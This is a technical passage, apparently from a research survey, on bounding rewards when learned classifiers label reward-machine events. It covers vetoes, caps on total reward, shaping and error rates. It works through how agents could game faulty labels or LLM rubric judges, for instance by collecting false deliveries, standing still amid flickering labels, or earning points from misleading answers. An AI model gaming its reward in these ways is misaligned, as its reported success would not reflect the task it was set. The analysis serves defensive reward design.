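The third machine subtracts the first reward when a label indicates a violation. Every path to u₁ earns the same 0.5, so the machine's state determines how much to subtract. With discounting, the penalty doesn't fully cancel the reward because it comes later. A much larger penalty would restore the bound, but a false alarm would incur the same penalty. The slides by Alechina and Logan even allow a penalty of minus infinity. With that penalty, if every step has a nonzero chance of a false alarm, every policy has an expected reward of minus infinity, and training cannot distinguish good policies from bad ones.

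Shaping rewards for progress don't need a separate fix. In Parac and Ardon's scheme, a terminal state has value 0, so entering u_R from u₁ gives a shaping reward of −0.9, the negative of the value of u₁. Over a complete episode, the discounted shaping rewards add up to the same constant whether the machine accepts or rejects, so they give a violating episode no advantage over a successful one.

The bound also limits the expected reward of an episode with a real violation. Let B be the most that an episode with a reported violation can earn, M the most that any episode can earn, and q the probability that a real violation is never reported in the labels. The expected reward is at most (1 − q)B + qM. For the delivery machine, where B = 0 and M = 1, this limit is q.

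### Violations reported after the last payment

The delivery machine ends the episode at u_A, after the last reward, so it never reads a later label. If the robot runs a red light at step 4 and receives its reward at step 5, and a roadside camera reports the violation at step 6, the robot keeps the reward. Such a violation therefore counts as unreported in the calculation of q for this machine. The same goes for a red light that the robot runs on its way back from the delivery, which may be a real violation but lies outside the episode.

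The simplest remedy is to delay the reward until any late reports of a violation have arrived. This is easy when training on recorded episodes. Parac and Ardon's offline training labels complete episodes before computing the rewards, so a vision-language model can use later frames to establish what happened earlier. In live training, the designer could keep the episode open for a fixed time after the delivery and give the reward at the end, but this also lengthens the period in which a false alarm can cancel the reward.

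### When the same judge awards the points and decides the veto

The check for a checklist fixes v as reported, tries every combination of the other criteria and calculates how much the answer can still earn. A weighted sum usually fails, because a violation removes only its share of the points. *CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), a method that revises the rubric during training, uses a product instead. When a judge decides that an answer has exploited a loophole, the method can add a "Resist" criterion against the trick. The reward is the share of criteria met, multiplied by 0 if the answer violates any Resist criterion and by 1 otherwise. In one case, the user wanted a script for a sports broadcast, but the model returned Python code, which met a criterion asking for "a script". The new Resist criterion required a broadcast script.

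This formula passes the check, with a bound of 0. Li, Song and colleagues write that the veto makes such hacking "categorically unprofitable", which is true of the violations that the judge reports. But Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct decides both the ordinary criteria and the vetoes, so one misleading passage may both earn undeserved points and hide the violation. The judge's average miss rate can then greatly understate how often the veto fails on high-scoring answers. Suppose the judge misses 100 of 1,000 violating answers, and 80 of those misses are among the 200 violating answers that it gives full points. Its average miss rate is 10%, but the veto fails for 40% of the violating answers that stand to gain the most.

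The wording of the criterion also matters. *CARE* phrases its Resist criteria so that "yes" means the answer is acceptable, so a judge that says "yes" too readily will miss violations. On medical questions, all five judges that Mahmoud and colleagues measured wrongly gave credit more often than they wrongly denied it. GPT-4o-mini wrongly gave credit in 10.3% of verdicts and wrongly denied it in 6.8%. If the criterion asked whether the answer *contains* the forbidden thing, the same tendency to say "yes" might cause false alarms instead of missed violations. A designer would have to test this, because the figures are averages over ordinary criteria, not vetoes.

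The veto helped in *CARE*'s experiments. With only the loophole-repair part of the method switched on, Qwen2.5-7B scored 82.9 on the instruction-following benchmark InfoBench, compared with 80.8 when the Resist criteria counted as ordinary criteria in the average. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, it scored 5.3 against 3.4. These gains depended on the quality of the vetoes. To decide whether an answer had exploited a loophole, the judge compared it with a reference answer by GPT-4.1. Stronger models agreed with 95.2% of the judge's decisions, but with only 65.3% when it had no reference answer. Training without reference answers lowered the InfoBench score to 77.4, below the 81.2 from ordinary rubric training without any veto, although the Arena-Hard score was still higher than with ordinary training (4.4 against 2.0). *CARE* acknowledges that a veto amplifies the harm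 from a badly specified constraint.

Several other rubric rewards withhold credit after a violation, but their bounds are often above 0:

- In *V-Rubrics*, the veto described earlier does not cover a separate reward for correct formatting. The model that checks the rubric sees the answer and the criterion but not the image, so it can catch only the visual errors that the criteria spell out.
- *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* groups the criteria into two to five dimensions, each with a failure clause such as "delays urgent care". If a clause applies, only its own dimension loses credit. With three equal dimensions, the answer can still earn two thirds of the reward. The judge returns a single verdict per dimension, so the skeleton contains no separate proposition for the violation. The clauses did have an effect. Adding a needless high-risk test to an answer lowered its reward by 5.8 points,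 whereas it raised the reward by 0.3 under a weighted sum.
- *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* sets the reward to 0 if the answer scores below 0.5 on any essential criterion, or between 0.5 and 1 on two of them. A single partial violation therefore does not trigger the veto.

A designer can make it harder to deceive both parts of the reward at once by giving the veto to a different judge or, where possible, to ordinary code. *RUBAS* (2026), a rubric reward for the safety of AI agents, uses deterministic programs to check every criterion except refusal, which a model judges. A program that reads the record of tool calls can determine whether the agent passed an unsafe argument, regardless of what the agent claims in its final message. But when the agent breaks a strict criterion, *RUBAS* penalizes only the corresponding dimension, and the other dimensions can still add to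 the total. To bound the reward at 0 after a violation, the designer would have to multiply the whole non-negative reward by the program's verdict, as *CARE* does with its judge's verdict.

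## Termination and limits on total reward

The longest-path calculation that bounds reward in violating episodes can also be applied to all episodes, where it gives the maximum total reward for any sequence of labels. This limit doesn't guarantee that an episode ends, or that it ends because the agent did the task. The delivery machine's total reward never exceeds 1, whatever the classifier outputs, but nothing in its table forces an episode to end. An episode that ends at u_A shows only that the classifier reported a pickup and then an arrival.

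### Whether the episode ends

To check termination, an analyst looks for a cycle among the reachable states that do not end the episode. If there is one, some label trace keeps the machine in it forever. A self-loop counts as a cycle, and nearly every useful machine has self-loops because the agent needs time between events. The delivery machine, for example, stays in u₁ on every label without h or v. If the classifier never outputs h, the task can run forever, even when the robot is parked at home with the package on board.

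A step limit guarantees termination for any classifier. The designer adds a counter that goes up by one with every label, regardless of its content, and ends the episode when it reaches T. This needs at most T + 1 copies of each state, or about 2,000 states for the delivery machine with T = 500. A clock in the environment's code does the same job with fewer states.

Labelling errors can also end an episode too early. Suppose the detectors for g and h each raise a false alarm on 1% of steps, independently, and the detector for v raises none. If a robot is parked at the roadside, away from both the depot and home, the detectors register a false pickup after 100 steps on average and a false arrival after another 100 on average, so the episode ends in u_A with full reward after about 200 steps.

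Even with perfect labels, reaching a terminal state does not always mean success. In the coffee task of Toro Icarte and colleagues, breaking a decoration and delivering the coffee both lead to terminal states, but only the delivery earns a reward. Parac and colleagues assume that the agent always knows for certain whether the episode has ended and whether it reached the goal, for instance because a person is supervising, even though its propositions are noisy. They compare this information with the machine's estimated final state and relearn the machine when the two disagree too much. This is a strong assumption, because a supervisor who can always recognise success could also give the reward.

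### Finding the cap

The cap is the largest total reward that any label trace can earn. An analyst can find it as follows:

1. Keep only the reachable states and usable edges. If several labels lead from one state to another, keep the largest reward among them.
2. Split the graph into its strongly connected parts, the largest groups of states in which every state leads to every other. Every cycle lies inside one group.
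3. Look in each group for a cycle whose rewards add up to more than zero. If no edge in the group has a negative reward, a single positive edge is enough, because some route leads back to its start. Otherwise, reverse the signs of the rewards and run the Bellman–Ford algorithm, a standard shortest-path method that detects such cycles.
4. If there is a positive cycle, labels can go round it again and again, and the total has no cap unless the episode has a step limit.
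5. If there is none, compute the longest path from the start to each state, using the rewards as lengths. The cap is the largest result.

Finding longest paths is hard in general graphs, but here Bellman–Ford finds one in time proportional to the number of states times the number of edges. It works because cutting a cycle out of a route never lowers the route's total reward, so some best route visits no state twice. In the delivery machine, each state forms its own group, the self-loops give 0 reward, and the longest path runs from u₀ through u₁ to u_A, so the total reward is at most 1.

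Discounting caps the total reward even when there is a positive cycle. If the reward at each step is at most 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, the discounted total cannot exceed 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100. But if doing the task properly gives a total of 1, this cap still allows a cycle to give up to 100 times as much.

Positive cycles can easily appear by accident. *Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (2023) describes a boat race in which the environment rewards the agent for hitting targets, on the assumption that it will also try to finish. If the targets reappear, the agent may get more reward by circling to hit them again than by finishing. The paper proposes giving the discounted sum of rewards only if the agent eventually finishes, a condition that an ordinary reward machine can't express directly. If the number of targets that count were capped, an ordinary machine could approximate this by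 recording how many the boat has hit and giving the reward for them at the finish. Either design might need a learned classifier to detect whether the boat has finished.

Creus Castanyer and colleagues require that no cycle in their machines have a positive total reward. In the locked-door task where a person noticed that the agent could drop the key, the corrected machine gives a reward of 0.1 for picking the key up and a penalty of 0.1 for losing it. Without the penalty, the agent could have gained 0.1 each time it dropped the key and picked it up again, so the correction would have introduced a positive cycle. They don't account for discounting, which makes each penalty slightly smaller than the reward before it, so the agent gains a little from each cycle. But the rewards and penalties alternate and shrink, so their discounted total never exceeds 0.1, which the agent can also get by picking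 up the key once and keeping it.

Wu, Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, go further and make every cycle a net loss. They generate random machines to test an algorithm that infers machines from recorded episodes. They first order the states and allow only transitions to later states, which rules out cycles. Then they add backward edges, each with a penalty larger than any reward the agent could collect while returning to the state where the edge starts.

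This rule works only if "the way back" includes routes through other backward edges. Suppose the edges 1→3 and 2→4 each give a reward of 10, and the backward edges are 4→1 and 3→2. No forward route leads from 1 to 4 or from 2 to 3, so if the rule considers only forward routes, a tiny penalty on each backward edge satisfies it. Yet the cycle 1→3→2→4→1 gives a total reward of almost 20. Running the cycle check on the finished machine would catch this. With learned labels, a penalty larger than the reward also has a drawback. If the classifier falsely reports that the key is lost and then corrects itself, a penalty equal to the reward leaves the agent's total reward unchanged, but a larger penalty reduces it.

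### What the cap is worth

The cap is among the most useful guarantees that survive a learned classifier. The safety clause works only if the classifier reports the violation, but the cap does not depend on any report being right. It limits what every labelling error can pay, including errors that the agent has learned to provoke. (This assumes that the machine runs on definite labels; belief tracking needs a separate argument.)

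Suppose an honest robot completes 90% of its deliveries and earns 0.9 per episode on average. Another policy exploits a flaw in the classifier, but the exploit works in only one episode in ten. If the total reward per episode is capped at 1, the exploit earns at most 0.1 on average, so training favours honest delivery. Even an exploit that always worked would earn at most 0.1 more than the honest robot. If the machine instead gave a reward of 1 for every reported arrival, and the exploit produced 50 false arrivals whenever it worked, the exploit would earn 5 on average and training would heavily favour it. The argument for a cap is strongest when a real success earns the whole cap, as in the delivery task. A cap of 100 would do little if a real success earned 1.

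An agent can still collect the full capped reward without doing the task, as the robot parked at the roadside does. Discounting can make a false delivery worth more than a real one if it happens sooner. At a discount factor of 0.99, a false delivery after 20 steps is worth 0.82, while a real one after 100 steps is worth 0.37. An agent can also stop after earning only part of the reward. In the robotic tasks of Creus Castanyer and colleagues, where ordinary code supplied the labels, the original rewards led agents to grasp an object without moving it to its destination, and a person had to rescale the rewards.

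Some temporal logics bound the value of every formula. In the discounted logic of *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (Alur, Bastani and colleagues, 2023), a formula has a value between 0 and 1 on every trace, even an infinite one. If p first holds after n steps, "eventually p" has value λⁿ, where λ is a discount factor below 1. If p first fails after n steps, "always p" has value 1 − λⁿ. The value of a conjunction is the smaller of the values of its two parts. Alur, Bastani and colleagues prove that when all the operators in a formula share one discount factor, there is a reward machine whose discounted rewards sum to exactly the formula's value.

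No labelling error can push such a reward above 1, but the logic weakens safety clauses, because a late violation lowers the value less than an early one. Suppose the delivery robot can get home only by running a red light, and λ = 0.99. Waiting raises the value of the clause "never run a red light" and lowers the value of the delivery. The best policy is to wait about 69 steps, run the light and go home, for a value of about 0.5. The original delivery machine would give no reward for this if the classifier reported the violation.

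### When the cycle is the task

In the Loop task of Parac and Ardon, the agent must repeatedly go to a red triangle, then a green one, then a blue one, so the designer wants a positive cycle. A simple machine for such a task has three states and gives a reward of 1 for each blue triangle that completes a lap. It never reaches a terminal state, so only a step limit ends the episode. Suppose the limit is 60 steps and the agent takes five steps to reach each triangle, or 15 per lap. An agent that actually visits the triangles gets a total reward of 4, but the cap is 20, because the machine needs only three labels to count a lap and can receive one at every step.

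Labels flicker when they change while the situation stays the same, and flickering labels can complete laps for an agent that stands still. Suppose the agent stands on the red triangle, and the first label correctly includes "red" and "triangle". Because "triangle" stays true, the machine completes the lap after a false "green" followed by a false "blue". (This assumes that the guards don't reject labels with two colours.) If each false colour appears independently with probability f per step, a lap takes 1 + 2/f steps on average, so standing still beats walking if f exceeds 1/7, or about 14%.

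The labels in Parac and Ardon's grid were much better than that. The vision-language model's precision and recall imply a false-positive rate of about 0.3% for green and for blue, so a stationary agent would need about 700 steps per lap. These rates are averages, so the labels might be worse on particular cells. But agents trained with the model's labels completed as many laps as those trained with true labels.

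The same calculation gives a very different result for the window in their robotic task, where the model's precision and recall imply that it labelled the window "fully open" in about 30% of the frames where it was not. If a machine gave a reward of 1 each time the window opened after being closed, and the errors were independent, an untouched closed window would earn a reward about once every five labels, or every 47 frames, since the model labels every tenth frame. Real errors probably persist from one labelled frame to the next, which would make these rewards less frequent. With a fixed classifier, the label would not change in a completely still scene, but the robot could change the image by moving its arm slightly.

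A designer can repair the Loop machine in several ways. The table shows the maximum total reward that any sequence of labels can produce in 60 steps under each repair.

| Machine | States | Cap over 60 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Original loop | 3 | 20 |
| Stops paying after four laps | 13 | 4 |
| Requires an empty cell between triangles | 6 | 10 |
| Ignores four labels after each triangle it counts | 15 | 4 |

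Limiting the number of laps to four caps the total reward for any classifier. But an agent can still collect all four rewards from flickering labels, possibly much sooner than it could by completing the laps, and an agent able to complete more than four laps has no reason to do so.

Requiring an intervening event helps only if the event is hard to produce without doing the task. Requiring an empty cell therefore achieves little in practice. An agent that stayed on the red triangle would also need the classifier to miss both the colour and the shape, but the agent can instead step off the triangle and back on. This takes a move or two and produces a correct "empty" label, after which the agent can wait for the next false colour as before.

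Ignoring labels for a few steps after each counted triangle works better here. Counted triangles are then at least five steps apart, so no sequence of labels can complete laps faster than an agent that really makes the trips. The designer has to know the shortest possible trip between triangles, because a wait that is too long makes the machine miss real visits, and one that is too short again allows false laps to be faster than real ones.

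### Shaping rewards that cancel

Shaping rewards for progress could create new positive cycles, but there is a standard construction that prevents this. The designer gives each machine state u a number Φ(u), called its potential, that reflects how close the state is to the goal. Let xₜ be the machine's state after t steps. The shaping reward for the next step is γΦ(xₜ₊₁) − Φ(xₜ), where γ is the discount factor. Over T steps, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

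[γΦ(x₁) − Φ(x₀)] + γ[γΦ(x₂) − Φ(x₁)] + … + γᵀ⁻¹[γΦ(x_T) − Φ(x_T₋₁)] = γᵀΦ(x_T) − Φ(x₀).

Every potential between the first and the last appears in the total once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. The labels determine which states the machine visits, but the cancellation happens whichever states those are. The total therefore depends only on the first state, the last state and, if γ is below 1, the number of steps.

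Parac and Ardon's formula assigns potentials of 2.69, 2.99 and 3.32 to the three states of the Loop machine. Without discounting, the shaping rewards over one lap are 0.30, 0.33 and −0.63, which add up to zero. The total reward for a false lap is therefore only the machine's own reward of 1.

Shaping leaves the best policy unchanged only if γ is the discount factor in the agent's objective and terminal states have potential 0, as they do in Parac and Ardon's scheme. The shaping rewards for a completed episode then total −Φ(x₀), whatever the agent did. Parac and colleagues instead define the potential as the number of machine states minus the distance to the accepting state. In their example, the accepting state has a potential of 4, the start state 3 and the rejecting state minus infinity. In practice, they use a large finite distance for the rejecting state.

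Suppose that distance is 100, so the rejecting state has potential −96, and that there is no discounting. If nothing cancels the final potential when the episode ends, a success earns 1 + 4 − 3 = 2 and a failure earns −1 − 96 − 3 = −100. An attempt that succeeds 90% of the time has an expected reward of −8.2, so the agent does better by staying in the start state and earning 0. Without shaping, the same attempt has an expected reward of 0.8.

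Step limits need similar care because they can end an episode in a state whose potential is not 0. Suppose the delivery machine has potentials of 0.81 at u₀ and 0.9 at u₁, and each episode is limited to 50 steps. With γ = 0.99, a robot that delivers at step 50 earns a discounted reward of 0.61, and one still carrying the package when time runs out earns nothing. The shaping total is −0.81 for the first robot and about −0.27 for the second, which shrinks the gap from 0.61 to 0.07. Subtracting the final potential when time runs out restores the gap.

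Intermediate rewards that only avoid positive cycles do not give the same guarantee. Creus Castanyer and colleagues argue that if there are no positive cycles, and the final reward exceeds anything the agent can collect before it, a policy that is best for the machine is also best for the original task. This can fail when success is uncertain. Suppose reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and the agent can choose between two routes. The first succeeds 60% of the time. The second succeeds 50% of the time but passes a key that gives 0.3. The second route averages a higher total reward, 0.8 compared with 0.6, although the first completes the task more often. The agent keeps the 0.3 even when it fails, whereas potential-based shaping would subtract it.

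A difference of potentials can also serve as the main reward. *ViStep-RL* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) trains agents on long visual tasks, such as reading the text in a series of images and later identifying the image that contained a certain word. It divides each task into subgoals, and a rule-based program checks which ones the agent's evidence currently supports. The potential is essentially the share of subgoals that pass this check, and the agent's reward at each step is the change in potential minus a penalty for errors. The final potential should not be 0 here, because the agent is working to raise it. The total reward cannot exceed 1, and losing and regaining a subgoal earns no net reward.

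Chen and colleagues compared this with a cumulative reward, which adds the current potential at every step. With ten equal subgoals and 20 steps, a subgoal that the agent completes at step 5 and keeps complete adds 0.1 to the total when changes in potential are rewarded, and 1.6 when the reward is cumulative. Agents trained on changes in potential had a full-completion rate 3.2 percentage points higher. If a learned judge replaced the program and briefly wrongly judged a subgoal complete, the change-based reward would rise and then fall by the same amount, but an error that lasted until the end of the episode would still raise the total.

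Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy for whatever reward it is added to. When learned labels determine that reward, the best policy after shaping is still the best policy for R(λ̂), which may not be best for the real task. If standing still among flickering labels is the best way to earn laps, it remains the best way after shaping. The agent may discover it sooner, because shaping rewards the first false colour immediately, while the machine alone gives a reward only at the end of a lap.

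## From error rates on single labels to errors in reward

A cap on total reward limits how much reward a labelling error can add, but not how often errors add reward. To estimate that frequency, a designer has to convert the accuracy on single labels into the probability that a whole episode earns the wrong reward.

### What an accuracy figure measures

The same detector can be called 99.5% accurate or 80% accurate, depending on whether accuracy means sensitivity and specificity or the share of positive reports that are right. In a worked example by Parac and colleagues, a robot moves around a grid of 108 cells, two of which contain a coffee machine, and a sensor detects the machines with 99% sensitivity and specificity. The robot is usually in a cell without a machine, where false alarms can occur, so only 65% of the sensor's reports of coffee are right. For 80% to be right, sensitivity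 and specificity would both have to be about 99.5%. When Parac and colleagues test agents at a "sensor confidence" of 80%, they mean that 80% of such reports are right.

Averages over propositions can also be misleading. In Parac and Ardon's robotic task, the vision-language model's labels were 85.7% accurate overall, but label quality varied greatly across the five propositions. The last column is calculated from the reported precision and recall.

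| Proposition | True in | Accuracy | Reported when true | Reported when false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer unlocked | 52% of frames | 98% | 98% | 1% |
| Window unlocked | 55% | 97% | 96% | 2% |
| Drawer open | 32% | 75% | 90% | 33% |
| Window fully open | 36% | 59% | 40% | 30% |
| Cube in drawer | 17% | 99% | 98% | 0.5% |

A single label of "fully open" is almost no evidence that the window is fully open, because the model is nearly as likely to output that label when the window is not fully open.

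A false label changes the reward only if the reward machine is in a state where that label matters. *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* (Verginis, Koprulu et al., 2022) describes a robot that must bring coffee to an office without entering a cell with an obstacle. On one route it does this correctly, but the estimated labels contain two errors: a false obstacle in the coffee cell and a false office in the cell next to the real one. The false obstacle sends the machine to its rejecting state, so it gives no reward for the delivery. The false office then has no effect, although without the false obstacle it would have triggered the reward one step early.

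### From steps to episodes

Suppose the label at each step is wrong with probability at most ε. Over an episode of T steps, the chance of at least one wrong label is at most Tε, because the chance that at least one of several events happens never exceeds the sum of their chances. This bound holds whether or not the errors are independent. If they are independent and each step has error rate exactly ε, the chance is 1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ.

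For 500 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, these are the 50% and 39% from the earlier example of false red-light alarms. At an error rate of 0.01%, they are 5% and 4.9%. Establishing independence therefore makes almost no difference here once the classifier is accurate enough to be useful.

The bound also limits the error in expected reward. If the total reward of an episode always lies between 0 and M, then for a fixed policy, its average under the learned labels differs from its average under the true labels by at most MTε.

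A designer can tighten the bound by counting only errors that can move the machine to the wrong state. In the delivery machine, errors about h don't matter in u₀, and errors about g don't matter in u₁. Suppose the robot spends 200 steps in u₀ and 300 in u₁, and the error rates per step are 0.01% for g, 0.05% for h and 0.01% for v. Counting every error gives a bound of 500 × 0.07%, or 35%. Counting only the relevant ones gives 200 × 0.02% + 300 × 0.06%, or 22%. The error rates must hold in the stage where the designer uses them, so an average over all stages isn't enough.

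The difference between wrong labels and wrong rewards can be large in practice. In Parac and Ardon's grid world, the vision-language model's error rates on the five propositions add up to 2.1% per step, or about one false label per episode of average length. If the errors were independent, about 63% of the recorded episodes would contain at least one. Yet agents trained on these labels, with no correction for errors, did as well as agents trained on true labels. (At test time, a small classifier with almost no errors supplied the labels.)

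Their experiment with randomly flipped labels gives a rough count of the labels that affect the machine's state. In the task with six objects, flip rates of 0.5%, 2% and 5% put the machine in the wrong state in 15%, 46% and 75% of episodes. Independent flips would produce these error rates if each episode had between 27 and 32 labels that put the machine in the wrong state when flipped. An average recorded episode in this grid world contains about 234 proposition labels, so most flips probably had no effect, although the test episodes may have been shorter.

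Longer tasks give errors more chances to affect the result. Parac and colleagues had agents visit a sequence of locations using sensors at 80% confidence, while their method, Prob-IRM, learned the reward machine from the noisy labels. Agents did well on sequences of up to three locations, somewhat worse on four and much worse on five. They argue that this happens because the chance of recording a successful episode without errors falls exponentially with the length of the task.

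### How many false labels an unearned payment needs

Some rewards are harder to trigger by mistake than others, and a designer can measure this without any data. The method is the two-copy search from the monotonicity check, with a price on each labelling error:

1. Run two copies of the machine from the start state. One reads the true labels and the other reads the reported labels.
2. At each step, allow every combination of a true label and a reported label, and charge one unit for each proposition on which they differ.
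3. Use a standard shortest-path algorithm to find the cheapest route to a pair of states where the copy with the reported labels has paid and the copy with the true labels has not.

For the delivery machine, there are at most 16 pairs of states and 64 combinations of labels, so the search is instant. It shows that a single label error is enough to make the reward wrong. The error can be a false pickup before a real arrival, a false arrival after a real pickup, or a missed red-light violation on an otherwise real delivery.

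Suppose the designer adds a second pickup sensor and requires both sensors to report the pickup at the same step. The true labels of the two sensors always agree, so a false pickup can now be registered only if both sensors are wrong at the same step. But this protects only against rewarding the agent when no pickup happened.

| Machine | Paid without a pickup | Paid without an arrival | Paid after a red light |
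|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor for each proposition | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second sensor for the pickup | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Second sensor for all three | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The whole machine's count is the smallest number in its row. A second pickup sensor raises it to 2 only if the designer can treat arrivals and violations as reliably labelled, for example because the robot's position comes from surveyed beacons and the junctions have their own cameras. In the last row, the machine requires both sensors to report an arrival but rejects if either reports a violation.

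Adding stages to a task doesn't raise the number of false labels the agent needs, because it can complete every stage but the last and then needs only one.

*An efficient algorithm for computing the edit distance of a regular language* (Kari, Konstantinidis and colleagues, 2014) solves the related problem of computing, for a given automaton, the smallest number d of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one accepted word into a different one. Fewer than d errors can never turn one accepted word into another, so a receiver can detect them. The receiver can also correct k errors if d is greater than 2k. The reward version needs only replacements, because each step produces exactly one label.

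The same rule applies to duplicate sensors. If two sensors disagree, one of them is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. A machine that requires both to report a pickup withholds an earned reward if either sensor misses it, which roughly doubles the rate of missed pickups compared with a single sensor. With three sensors and a majority vote, it takes two errors to report a false pickup or miss a real one.

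How much a second sensor helps depends on whether its false alarms are independent of the first one's. Suppose each pickup sensor raises a false alarm on 0.1% of steps. With one sensor, the chance of a false pickup in 500 steps can be as high as 50%. If a pickup counts only when two independent sensors both report it, both are wrong on one step in a million, and the chance is at most 0.05%. But if the second sensor repeats half of the first one's false alarms, the chance can be as high as 25%.

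A camera and a scale under the cargo bay share few causes of error, but two questions to the same vision-language model about the same picture probably share many. An analyst who suspects a shared cause can count all the labels that it could make wrong together as one unit. The two questions then count as one sensor, and the score falls back to 1.

### When the same error repeats

The gold-mining example of Li and colleagues shows how shared causes can mislead a system that estimates its own progress. A robot that digs k times in a cell with a 0.3 chance of gold can raise its estimate of having gold to 1 − 0.7ᵏ, or 0.96 after nine digs, while the true chance stays at 0.3. The formula would be correct for k different cells with independent contents, but in a single cell only the first dig provides evidence. Since the robot receives a penalty of 0.02 for each step it moves and none for digging,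 it can raise its estimate without penalty by digging repeatedly.

In another of their environments, a robot has to make sure three kitchen chores are done. From outside the kitchen, it estimates a one-in-three chance that any given chore is already done. The same kind of update counts this estimate again at every step, so the robot's confidence rises while it wanders outside, and it often never enters the kitchen.

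In the gold task, updating the belief only on the first dig in each cell fixes the problem. This doesn't work for camera images, because the program has no list of which images show the same situation. Li and colleagues instead train a recurrent network to predict the machine state from the whole history. The network worked well in all their environments, but its training data had to include the true machine states.

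True labels determined the reward in these experiments, so the agent gained nothing from an inflated belief. Prob-IRM instead bases the reward on the belief. Parac and colleagues show that when a robot stays at a coffee machine and its sensor keeps reporting coffee, its belief that it has coffee rises from 0.65 to 0.88 and then 0.96, without any new information. The same would happen in a cell where the sensor always reports coffee by mistake. They found little practical effect in their experiments, but their simulated sensors mostly failed at random, and a trained classifier is more likely to fail repeatedly in the same place.

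In Parac and Ardon's grid world, such failures could be concentrated in a few pictures. The world has 64 cells and 10 fixed layouts, so the agent can see at most 640 different pictures. An error rate of 0.5% could mean that the model mislabels each picture occasionally, or that it always mislabels about three of them, which an agent could learn to visit.

### How belief tracking works

Belief tracking replaces the single current state of the machine with a probability for each state. In RM-VLM, Parac and Ardon update these probabilities after each report. For every possible true label, the program multiplies three numbers:

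- the current probability of a machine state;
- the prior probability of that true label in that state;
- the probability that the detectors would produce the actual report if that label were true.

It assigns each product to the state the machine would reach given the true label. It then adds up the products for each state and rescales the totals to sum to 1.

In their worked example, an agent has to reach a red object, and each detector detects 90% of true cases and gives a false positive in 5% of the others. If the model outputs "red" but no shape, a machine that treats the labels as true gives the full reward. But every object in this world has a shape, so the "red" label is probably wrong, and belief tracking keeps 94% of the belief in the start state. If the model outputs "red" and "circle", 84% of the belief moves to the accepting state. With a reward of 1 for success, belief tracking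 would give the agent about 0.06 in the first case and 0.84 in the second.

The table gives success rates in the grid world when Parac and Ardon flipped labels at random, both in training and in the machine's input at test time. They judged success by the true labels.

| Task | Labels flipped | Labels trusted | Belief without constraints | Belief with constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six objects in colour order | 0.5% | 84% | 74% | 91% |
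| | 2% | 55% | 0% | 79% |
| | 5% | 16% | 0% | 52% |
| Three colours, no triangles | 0.5% | 82% | 80% | 90% |
| | 2% | 70% | 75% | 85% |
| | 5% | 42% | 59% | 79% |

In the first task, belief tracking without the constraints did worse than trusting the labels, because it spread the belief too thinly over the machine's states. The method also needs the detectors' error rates, and this experiment used the correct ones. When Parac and Ardon gave it half the true rate in the first task, success did not fall. Doubling the true rate lowered success by two percentage points at 2% noise, but reduced it to zero at 5%. In ordinary use, they estimate the rates from episodes with true labels, so belief tracking still needs labelled data.

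The flips in this test were independent, as the method assumes. The robotic tasks had real errors, and the results there were less predictable. When the task was to close and lock the drawer and window, agents succeeded 16% of the time if they trusted the labels, 53% with belief tracking and 97% with true labels. That task and the task of opening the same drawer and window both depend on the two worst-labelled propositions, yet on the opening task belief tracking did as well as true labels. Error rates for single propositions therefore don't determine how well an agent will do.

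A different training algorithm reached 92% on the closing task from the same vision-language labels, though it did worse on both tasks that involved a cube. The gap between 53% and 97% therefore depends on the training algorithm as well as the label errors.

The machine's structure can also affect how errors build up. In a coffee-delivery task where every sensor was noisy, Parac and colleagues found that agents did better with a machine learned by Prob-IRM than with the correct handwritten one. The handwritten machine let a little belief leak from the start state to the accepting state at each step, which could end the episode too soon, while the learned machine leaked more slowly.

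### Which proofs survive belief tracking

The cap on total reward still holds in RM-VLM. The reward at each step is the change in an expected total, so the rewards add up to the expected total at the end of the episode. That expected total is a weighted average of the totals on the possible paths through the machine. None of those totals exceeds the cap, so their average can't either. This holds even if the error rates or prior probabilities are wrong, because they affect only the weights. With discounting, the agent's return is a weighted average of the expected totals at each step, so it can't exceed the cap either. This argument covers only the task reward; the shaping rewards need the separate treatment described earlier.

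Prob-IRM's reward machines assign 1 to success and −1 to failure. The reward at each step is the increase in belief in the accepting state minus the increase in belief in the rejecting state, so the undiscounted total always lies between −1 and 1.

The rule "no reward after a reported violation" becomes a matter of degree, as explained earlier, and the degree depends on the prior. Suppose the delivery robot is again certainly in u₁, the prior probability of running a red light is 0.1% per step, and the detector for v has 99% sensitivity and specificity. When the detector reports a violation, the chance that it is real is

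(0.99 × 0.001) / (0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 9%.

Only 9% of the belief moves to u_R, so the robot can still earn about 91% of the reward by going home. The 9% is a sensible estimate if violations are as rare as the prior assumes. But if the robot starts running the light on half its trips, 99% of the reports at that junction will be right, and the formula will still withhold only 9% of the reward until someone updates the prior.

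A designer can keep the strict rule by treating v separately. The program tracks beliefs about the pickup and the arrival, but it sets all later rewards to 0 once the detector reports a violation. The proof about reported violations then holds again, but a false alarm lowers the reward more than it would under belief tracking.

### How much testing a bound needs

All these calculations need error rates, and showing by testing that a rate is very low takes a lot of data. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent samples is (1 − p)ⁿ. This is 5% when p is about 3/n, so a test with no errors shows with 95% confidence that the rate is below roughly 3/n.

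Suppose a designer wants at most a 1% chance of any wrong label in a 500-step episode. The bound Tε requires an error rate of at most 0.01/500, or 0.002% per step. Establishing this rate takes 150,000 samples (3/0.00002) if the test finds no errors, and about 237,000 if it finds one.

Consecutive frames of a video are not independent samples, so 150,000 frames from a few long drives prove much less than 150,000 independent ones. Sampling whole episodes is safer. If 300 independent episodes all produce the correct reward, the designer can conclude with 95% confidence that the policy earns a wrong reward in at most about 1% of episodes. This also takes 150,000 labelled steps, but the steps within an episode don't have to be independent, and label errors that don't change the reward don't count as failures. However, the result applies to only one machine and one policy, whereas a per-step error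 rate can be used for several machines.

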